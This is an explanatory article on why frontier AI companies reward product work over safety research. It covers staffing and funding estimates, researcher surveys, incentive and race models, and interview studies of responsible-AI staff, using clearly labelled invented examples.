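# Why AI companies reward shipping products over safety research, and what has been tried to change it

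## Safety researchers, product teams and what they compete for

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to their models and also employ people who study how the models might cause harm. Critics often complain that these companies reward selling models, and building stronger ones to sell, far more than studying harm.

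Several groups have a stake in that complaint. Product teams turn models into products that customers use and pay for. Capability researchers design and run the training that makes models stronger. Safety researchers inside the company look for ways to make the models less likely to cause serious harm. Outside researchers do similar work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes, but they depend on the companies for access to the strongest models. Embedded evaluators are independent assessors, but a company gives them access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

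Safety researchers and product teams draw on the same people, money, compute and time. Someone who can find out why a large model misbehaves can usually also help improve its coding, so the groups recruit from one pool. Money goes into budgets and pay, part of which is equity (shares, or rights to shares). Employees come to own their equity on a schedule called vesting, and normally lose the unvested part if they leave. Compute is the computing power needed to train, study and run models, measured in chips or chip-hours. A chip serving customers cannot run a safety experiment at the same time. Time matters most just before a release, when giving a tester three more weeks with a finished model would delay a product that others want to launch.

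### What counts as safety research

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and dangerous-capability evaluation (testing whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon). Safety work is a broader category that also includes monitoring how people use a model, filters against misuse, security and pre-release testing.

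Work that improves both safety and capabilities is hard to classify. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) defines safety research by its primary aim. The definition includes research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving capabilities, and excludes any risk reduction that stronger models would bring anyway. Applying it requires someone to judge motives, and a company has reason to judge its own generously.

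Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves both safety and product goals. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This makes the model less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions and more likely to follow requests, which is much of what customers pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats the method as incremental safety research and observes that safety investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. The extent to which safety research also makes models more capable or easier to sell is called capability spillover.

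A second dispute is about which harms AI safety covers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Technical research alone includes many topics. In *Expert Survey*, a study of research priorities, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of safety and security.

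These choices move the numbers a good deal. Take an invented company with 2,000 employees and work out its safety share, meaning the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety:

| What the company counts as safety | Staff added | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Plus monitoring and misuse filters | 60 | 120 | 6% |
| Plus security | 120 | 240 | 12% |
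| Plus training models to follow instructions | 100 | 340 | 17% |

Everyone does the same job in every row. The total matters as much as the label. If the company has 500 research staff and counts its 60 safety researchers as a share of those staff alone, the figure rises from 3% to 12%. A safety share is therefore close to meaningless without a named total and a stated definition. The same is true of shares of compute, some of which have been measured.

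### How many people do it

One public count, compiled by hand in September 2025, put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. The count's compiler had estimated about 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical research.

The compiler searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the size of each from its website, team pages, LinkedIn and published output. He described each figure as an intuitive guess. The technical list had 70 entries. The UK government's AI Security Institute was the largest, with 50 people. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta's safety group 5. These four frontier companies together had 90 people, about 15% of the technical total.

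Readers who worked in the field disputed the count in both directions, but most thought it too low. It covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses a university researcher who spends half the week on alignment without using the word. It also largely left out Chinese institutes. A member of one Berkeley research centre counted 18 technical staff there, while the list had 10, and another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. One critic noticed that each revision had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current figure, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people on the technical side.

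The count may be too high because some of the organisations listed have broad remits. A Cambridge centre was listed with 25 people, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. The list also contained one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The rise from 400 to 1,100 is less reliable than either total, because the 2025 list included organisations that the 2022 list had missed. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better searching. The fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is biased downwards. The compiler gave each organisation its present size from the year of its founding, which overstates staff numbers in the early years. Extending that rate by one year gives about 730 technical staff in 2026, but this is an extrapolation rather than a count.

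Fellowships that train newcomers in AI safety expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Many reportedly accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although that figure comes from research not yet published. Some people will have attended more than one programme, and some fellowships leave places empty because they judge too few applicants good enough. Even so, the field had roughly 1,100 posts in 2025, so it does not seem to lack people who want to join. By comparison, OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, across all roles.

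### How much money goes into it

Spending is harder to add up because foundations, governments and companies record it separately and under different labels. Philanthropy funds a good deal of the work outside the companies. For instance, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey by Grace and colleagues. Public money funds the AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which together account for about 135 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count.

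The headcount allows a rough check on the sum. Excluding staff at the frontier companies leaves about 990 people. If each costs an assumed $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total is about $300 million a year. Halving or doubling the assumed cost gives about $150 million or $600 million. This estimate covers only staff costs and can't replace a record of grants. It also includes some people at commercial start-ups whom neither foundations nor governments pay.

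Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far more than the salary bill on any assumption about salaries, but the ratio between the two would be misleading. The announcements cover several years of construction, while the salary bill covers one year of work and leaves out the compute that outside researchers buy or borrow. Data centres also run the companies' own safety experiments as well as serving paying customers, so part of the investment supports safety research. Most importantly, a data centre and a research group are different kinds of purchase, and nobody proposes that safety research should cost as much as the world's supply of AI chips. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show how far safety research falls short of what would be sensible.

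### What researchers say they want

The main evidence on whether researchers want AI safety research to get more priority is a survey series that AI Impacts, a small research group, has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading machine-learning venues. Grace and colleagues gave respondents the definition above and asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it is prioritised now. In 2016, 49% answered "more" or "much more". The share rose to 68% in 2022 and was 70% of 1,329 answers in 2023.

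AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a newer wave of the survey. It was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, so the opinions were nearly two years old when they appeared. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that 72% wanted more or much more safety research. That share has hardly changed since 2022.

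The wording leaves some doubt about what respondents had in mind. In 2023 half of them saw an extra example of safety research, on bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues report that the addition made no difference to the results, and they pooled the two halves. Trout notes that in the same data the combined share for "more" and "much more" held steady while the share for "much more" fell. He takes this as a sign that respondents see catastrophic risks as the neglected part, but a shift between two adjacent answers is weak evidence for that. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and his article argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes.

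The results may also be skewed by who answered. About 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues looked for differences between people who responded and people who didn't, and found none large enough to change the results much; only about a tenth of their respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. More important here, the survey team thinks staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the sample came. The series therefore measures opinion in the wider field much better than opinion inside the frontier companies, where the budgets are set. Researchers from AI developers did join academics in drawing up *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but they chose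 to attend a safety conference and may not be typical of their colleagues.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different survey, with 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. An open question asked what one thing worried respondents most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while more named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The paper criticises the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers to put probabilities on human extinction, arguing that this hides the diversity of opinion in the field. The two results can both be right, because AI Impacts counts research against malicious use as safety research, and researchers can want more work on a risk that isn't their main worry. A majority of the same respondents also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role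 in setting priorities for AI research, which is more directly relevant to incentives than estimates of extinction risk are.

People who cite the 70% approvingly tend to overlook that the question was about what *society* should prioritise and mentioned no trade-offs, which weakens the result. Grace and colleagues also described to respondents the worry that an advanced system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. It seems that many researchers want more safety research done but don't conclude that they should do it themselves.

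So the surveys make it unlikely that the field is small simply because researchers don't care about safety, but they don't show that many would switch to it if they could. The claim to test is that incentives explain most of the rest: what companies measure, pay for and equip, and what they would lose by waiting. Trout makes the central economic argument, that competition rewards a company for fixing faults customers meet often, such as invented facts, because the fix helps sell the product. Preventing rare catastrophes brings no such return, and much of their cost would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people other than those whose decisions led to it.

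The main counter-argument is that product revenue pays for the safety researchers at frontier companies and the models they study. Someone who wants to know how the most capable systems deceive, or whether they can break into a network, needs such a system to examine, and no university trains one. On this view, a company that slowed its products to favour safety would soon have less money for safety research and older models to test. Both claims can be true, since revenue may raise total spending on safety while incentives keep safety's share low. The two sides disagree about whether a frontier company with the same revenue but different incentives would do noticeably more safety research.

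## How rewards inside a company favour work that can be measured

Employees with several duties tend to put their effort where the employer can see the results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of this tendency, which explains how a company can value safety highly and still get very little of it. The paper uses the example of paying teachers by test scores, which critics argued would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test left out.

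### A model of an employee with several tasks

Suppose an employer wants both new features and safety checks from the same employee, and can't observe how much effort goes into either. It sees only results, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck. It pays a fixed salary plus a reward for whatever results it can measure:

wage = salary + *a* × (measured features) + *b* × (measured safety)

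The employee knows the rates *a* and *b* and decides how to divide her effort. She works on a task until the effort of another hour would outweigh the extra pay.

If features were her only task, the best rate for the employer to set would be

*a* = *B*′ / (1 + *rC*″*σ*²)

where *B*′ is what a little more effort is worth to the employer, *r* is the employee's dislike of uncertain pay, *C*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measured result. A noisier measure calls for a lower rate, because a high one would turn her pay into a lottery and she would want a larger salary to put up with it.

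Safety checks take hours she could spend on features, so raising *a* increases the reward she gives up for each hour of checking. If the two tasks tire her equally, she will do some of each only when *a* and *b* are equal. But if safety checks leave nothing to measure, *b* is zero however much the employer cares about them, and any reward for features will lead her to put all her effort into features.

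Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a flat salary. This holds even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly and the employee doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a fair amount of work for a salary alone and will divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

In milder cases the employer should still reward the measured task, but at less than its full value. If an extra hour on features is worth 100 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured safety work worth 150 an hour, the employer gains 100 and loses 75, so the best reward is at most 25 an hour. When doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding features could instead increase safety work, for instance if building a feature left the engineer with the tools to test it.

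Some evidence from ordinary businesses fits the model. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents when each salesperson's sales were hard to measure, and this difficulty was the best predictor of their choice. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

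Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model best fits commissions and piece rates. Frontier companies pay salaries, bonuses and equity, so results affect pay through reviews and promotions. The argument still applies if the people who decide on promotions rely largely on what they can see.

### One engineer's week

Suppose an engineer has 40 hours a week to divide between building features and looking for ways those features could cause harm. Building features earns her 100 an hour, counting bonuses and better chances of promotion, and is worth the same to the company. The company values safety work at 150 an hour and would pay that for every hour it noticed. But reviewers notice only 40% of the safety work, so she can expect 60 an hour.

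An employee might earn 4,000 by spending a 40-hour week on features. Each hour she moved to safety would reduce her pay by 40 but give the company an extra 50 of value. With an even split, she would earn 3,200 and the company would get 5,000 of value instead of 4,000. Unless she cared enough about safety to give up 40 an hour, she would spend all 40 hours on features, even if no one at the company were hostile to safety.

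The company could equalise the rewards by paying 250 for each hour of safety work it notices, which brings the expected reward to 100. She would then have no reason to refuse an even split. But this balance depends on reviewers noticing 40% of the work. If they notice 35%, safety work earns an expected 87.5 an hour and she goes back to features. If they notice 45%, it earns 112.5 and she stops working on features. The higher rate also gives her more reason to choose safety work that reviewers will notice, which may not be the work that matters most.

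Flat pay of 4,000 a week would remove the conflict, and the company could ask for 20 hours of each kind of work, but she might work less. Her time is worth an average of 125 an hour when divided evenly between the two, so the company is better off as long as she works more than 32 hours.

With two engineers, the company could give one only feature work and the other only safety work. Together they would produce 10,000 of value a week, compared with 8,000 if both held the original mixed job. The feature engineer could keep her strong incentives because she would have no safety work to neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker rewards for results in the second. The safety engineer's pay would then vary less with results, but her salary could be just as high.

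### Why safety results are hard to reward

Reviewers may notice much less than 40% of work against rare catastrophes. When such work succeeds, an accident doesn't happen, and the person who prevented it has nothing to show reviewers. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), a study of people responsible for ethics at technology companies, observed that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch. An employee who talks colleagues out of a harmful product may therefore have no public record of her best work.

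Waiting for evidence of a safety team's effect doesn't help much either. Imagine that a model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each year and that a safety team halves that risk. The chance of a year without a serious accident rises from 99% to 99.5%, so a manager who sees such a year learns almost nothing about whether the team did its job. Even 20 years would probably pass without a serious accident, with or without the team's work. A team that launches a feature, by contrast, can show within days how many people used it.

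Safety staff also produce results that colleagues would rather not have. If a tester finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, the product team has to fix the problem or postpone the launch. People see the delay at once and can estimate its cost, while the benefit is preventing a harm that might never have occurred anyway.

Some safety results are easy to count, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Rewarding those results helps, but it creates the same bias towards measurable work within safety work itself, because people then have reason to improve the count and neglect dangers that nobody has a test for.

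### What responsible-AI staff report

Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on matters such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. People who do this work have described their incentives to researchers. Metcalf and colleagues did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. At nearly every meeting of ethics staff they attended, people discussed how hard it was to get a measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews. One interviewee said employees' incentives came from revenue, launches and user engagement.

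*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports much the same from 26 interviews across 19 organisations. Most interviewees named the lack of suitable metrics as one of their biggest problems. Those in product teams often had to restate their work in terms of clicks, new users or customer retention. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers couldn't work out how to present this work in their performance evaluations. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

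*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on promotion and personal risk. It draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and conferences. Companies based decisions on a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and tended to judge employees by how much they contributed to those figures. They were therefore more likely to promote people who met launch dates than people who stopped to examine an ethical concern. A former intern said that to slow a product down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by adding friction. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

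One person Ali and colleagues interviewed, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to expose any problem found near a launch and saw no protection for anyone who did. Another said it was risky to be loud about slowing things down, and several thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Staff without formal authority relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations could break. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters, describes a healthy safety culture as one that allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when safety demands it. The interviewees mostly lacked that kind of permission.

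*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly different account, based on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product-management roles. Respondents could take small steps, such as a review within their own team, without any special incentive, but they needed incentives from the organisation for more demanding ones, such as an audit or a delayed shipment. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely with commitment from leaders and stated principles. This is an association from a survey, so it may partly reflect companies that were more careful to begin with. Many participants worked outside AI development, because using generative AI at work was enough to qualify for the study.

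Conditions seem to have improved since the earliest interviews. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that self-motivated advocates drove much of the early responsible AI work, whereas many companies now assign it formally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found greater awareness and more professional routines, but still uneven support from organisations. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry but also have a stake in it.

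This evidence relies heavily on what staff say about their own jobs. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, although those with the most serious grievances may have been the least free to do so. The interviews are good evidence that staff feel drawn to work that is measured, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much their work would change under different rewards.

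### How far the findings apply to safety researchers

Most of the interviewees reviewed or advised on other people's products. The findings probably apply fairly well to pre-release testers and people who monitor misuse at frontier companies, because they are in a similar position. The findings apply less well to alignment or interpretability researchers, because they produce papers and methods that others can judge. Rakova and colleagues excluded anyone whose role was purely research.

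Safety researchers also face a harder measurement problem than people who work on bias. A company can measure a hiring tool's bias on today's applicants, but it can't observe how often a future model causes a catastrophe. Safety researchers may find it easier to be heard, though. Some of Rakova's interviewees called responsible AI a taboo subject at work, while participants from frontier companies in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI systems that improve AI. These participants also described strong commercial incentives and a focus on rapid capability development, so open discussion doesn't mean that safety work brings promotion.

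There seem to be no interview studies that ask frontier safety researchers how their employers reward them. Companies' published safety frameworks offer only indirect evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of these documents, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly for a commitment to build awareness of risk into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good habits could score low if its document lacks detail.

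### Whether a separate safety team solves the problem

The strongest practical lesson of the several-tasks model is that a separate team protects time for safety work from the demands of building features. Its members don't have to do safety work in their free time, and a manager who understands the work can judge its quality instead of waiting for accidents.

However, someone still has to decide how large the team should be. Suppose a manager at the invented company has ten posts to fill. Each feature engineer produces 4,000 a week that the manager's superiors can see. Each safety engineer produces 6,000, of which they see 2,400. A manager whose career depends on visible results will fill all ten posts with feature engineers. The manager now faces the same distorting incentive that the engineer faced when she chose how to spend her week. Trout thinks managers' incentives probably favour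 short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, though he hasn't measured this.

The interviews suggest that managers at each level may be constrained by the people above them. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers controlled the time and money they needed. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' study saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders. According to Ali and colleagues, leaders chose launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. A safety team therefore needs a budget from someone who is willing to fund work without visible results and can defend that choice to those above.

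Giving safety work to a separate team also has drawbacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide work, since producing output and maintaining its quality can't always be assigned to different people. An engineer who chooses training data makes safety decisions as part of that work, whatever her job title. Once a safety team exists, product staff may also treat safety as that team's responsibility. Some of the ethics staff in the 2023 interviews met this reaction even where only the product team understood the model well enough to fix it. A director told the same researchers that small teams couldn't keep auditing all of a company's products.

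Responsible-AI teams also risk being isolated from product managers. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about such teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team can't influence the decisions of product managers who have never heard of it.

A company can keep a specialist team and still make product staff responsible for involving it early. A few participants in the 2023 study worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and had a committee to review sensitive cases, and they generally liked this. Smith and colleagues also cite research on German start-ups where ethical practices took hold because staff treated them as both an individual and a shared duty. Shared duties conflict with the 1991 model, in which making two people responsible for one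 task only exposes both to chance errors in measuring it. The model leaves out what colleagues learn from each other, which may be the main benefit of sharing the work.

### Prestige as a reward for safety research

Safety research can bring rewards that a company's review system doesn't. A researcher who publishes a well-regarded paper gains a reputation that other employers can see. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that found the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Companies benefit too. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as a safety company, and published research helps make that claim credible to people it wants to hire. If prestige were worth more than 40 an hour to the engineer in the example, she would choose safety work with no change to her pay.

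This is a serious objection to the idea that companies reward only products, although there is little direct evidence of how much prestige counts in hiring or promotion. The objection is weaker for safety work, because prestige goes to work that is new and public, and much safety work is neither. A confidential test that delays a launch may protect more people than a paper does, but outsiders will never hear of it. One practitioner interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said that problems specific to a product may have too little research merit to publish, and that privacy rules can prevent the data from being published. A safety researcher who wants a reputation therefore has reason to work on a publishable question rather than on the product her company is about to release.

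## Why competition and costs borne by others reduce spending on safety

Even a company that could measure and reward all of its employees' safety work would have reason to fund too little of it. The company pays the full cost of preventing an accident, but much of the damage would fall on people outside the company, which economists call an externality. Competition makes this worse because a company that moves slowly may lose the market to a faster competitor.

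### An accident that mostly harms other people

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost $10 billion. Spending *x* on prevention cuts that chance to 10% × e^(−*x*/$100 million), so the first $100 million brings it down to 3.7% and the next $100 million to 1.4%. The company bears a tenth of any loss, and other people bear the rest.

In millions of dollars, the expected loss is 1,000 × e^(−*x*/100). Society does best when spending and expected loss add up to as little as possible:

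total = *x* + 1,000 × e^(−*x*/100)

More spending is worthwhile until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − 10 × e^(−*x*/100) = 0, so *x* = 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230

The company counts only a tenth of the loss, so it minimises *x* + 100 × e^(−*x*/100). The derivative is 1 − e^(−*x*/100), which is zero when *x* is zero and positive for any higher spending. Each dollar spent therefore saves the company less than a dollar, so its best choice is to spend nothing.

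Spending $230 million would reduce the chance of an accident to 1% and the total cost to society from $1 billion to $330 million. But the company's own expected costs would rise from $100 million to $240 million. The result changes quickly if the company bears more of the loss:

| Share of the loss the company bears | Its best spending | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | $0 | 10% |
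| 20% | $69 million | 5% |
| 50% | $161 million | 2% |
| 100% | $230 million | 1% |

A company may pay only a small share of the cost of the harm it causes, either because victims can't prove who harmed them or because the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. For the largest frontier companies, that limit would matter only in a catastrophe, so the share they pay of a smaller loss depends mostly on the law. Liability rules and compulsory insurance can raise that share.

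The gap between what prevention is worth to society and what a company can earn from it may be much larger when lives are at risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a value of life that implies people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the risk were spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention, depending on how well the spending worked. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. A company that reduced the risk would have no way to collect $100,000 from everyone it protected.

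### How a race reduces precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

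Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When *μ* is high, capability affects the result much more than cutting corners does.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its precaution by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

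*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a value above 1, teams take complete precautions. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from the risk it has added to its own AI.

Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting further, which leaves little safety in a close race. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

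| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

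Frontier companies publish test scores when they release AI models, so they are probably closest to the public-knowledge case, although they can keep unreleased models secret. The theoretical model's other assumptions fit them less well. It assumes that only one team wins a prize and that a losing team can't cause a disaster. In practice, a company that comes second can still sell its AI model and cause an accident with it.

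Being first brings more than initial sales. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists a better reputation, access to data, hardware and talent, and customers who find it costly to switch. It argues that companies could keep cutting back on safety until winning was barely worthwhile, even with all these advantages.

### What later race models change

Teams in Armstrong's model choose how careful to be, but real companies have to buy both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) therefore models firms that buy compute and divide it between the two. In this model, *α* and *β* are how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the firms are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and increases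 it when *θ* is smaller.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, so that four times the compute doubles performance, and a firm quadruples its spending on both performance and safety. If *θ* is 2, the extra safety spending doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the doubled performance divides them by four, so the odds halve overall. If *θ* is 0, performance has no effect on safety and the odds double. More money for AI development can therefore make it either safer or more dangerous.

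Subsidies have similarly mixed effects. A large enough subsidy to one firm makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it no longer has to hurry. A small subsidy can raise the risk, even if it goes to the firm that fears a disaster more, because the less careful firm may cut corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer at many settings but didn't prove them. They also cite a 2022 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The 2013 warning about shared information therefore doesn't always apply.

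The effect of adding competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely below the critical number and more likely above it.

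These models combine two forces, the damage that falls on others and the prize for beating rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates them by asking how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the risk before a company accepted it. For *N* identical companies, the required reduction is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. If all the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, *r* alone would be enough. With three companies and Gan's chosen values, the common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month. A racing company requires 8.3%, of which 0.5 points come from ignoring risk to the others and 7.5 from the prize.

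The predicted chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies race, putting 50% of their compute into capability research and finishing in 18 months. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Removing the prize for speed while companies still ignored the risk to others would lower the chance from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each company count all the risk its own research creates would lower it from 75% to 33%. The prize and the ignored risk multiply each other's effects, because a company that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third of the reward to justify hurrying.

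Gan presents these numbers as an illustration. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set *κ* so that the companies would choose the 50% he had assumed. He attributes 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize in the main case, and 44% if the starting danger is 25% instead. Both figures are averages over the order in which the two forces are removed. The calculation supports the view that making companies pay for damage would not be enough alone, but it can't measure how much of today's haste comes from each force.

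It is less clear whether one company's restraint would slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, when one company slows slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize for winning is large enough. With three companies, the prize must be worth more than three times what each would keep without winning. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up. The answer matters for companies' promises that depend on what their rivals do.

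None of these models was tested against the behaviour of real companies, but AI companies do face the financial pressure the models assume. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and faced pressure to justify those valuations with steadily better AI models. They also risked losing customers to cheaper AI models that anyone can download and run.

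### When business customers pay for accidents

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for a safer one.

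The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and each firm then negotiates its own access fee. The firms decide how much further training to do on their own data, then compete for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, though Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable too. The provider gains from a safer model because it can charge more for it.

Accident costs fall as *b*/*k*^*β*, where *k* is the amount of useful safety data, *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce and *β* is how quickly they fall. If each unit of data costs *λ*, and each extra unit of cost reduces a firm's profit by *A*, the firm minimises

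*A* × *b*/*k*^*β* + *λ* × *k*, which gives *k* = (*β* × *b* × *A*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

Safety training by the provider counts towards this amount, though less per unit of data because it is less relevant to the firm's business. When the provider does more training, firms do less of their own, but the total never falls.

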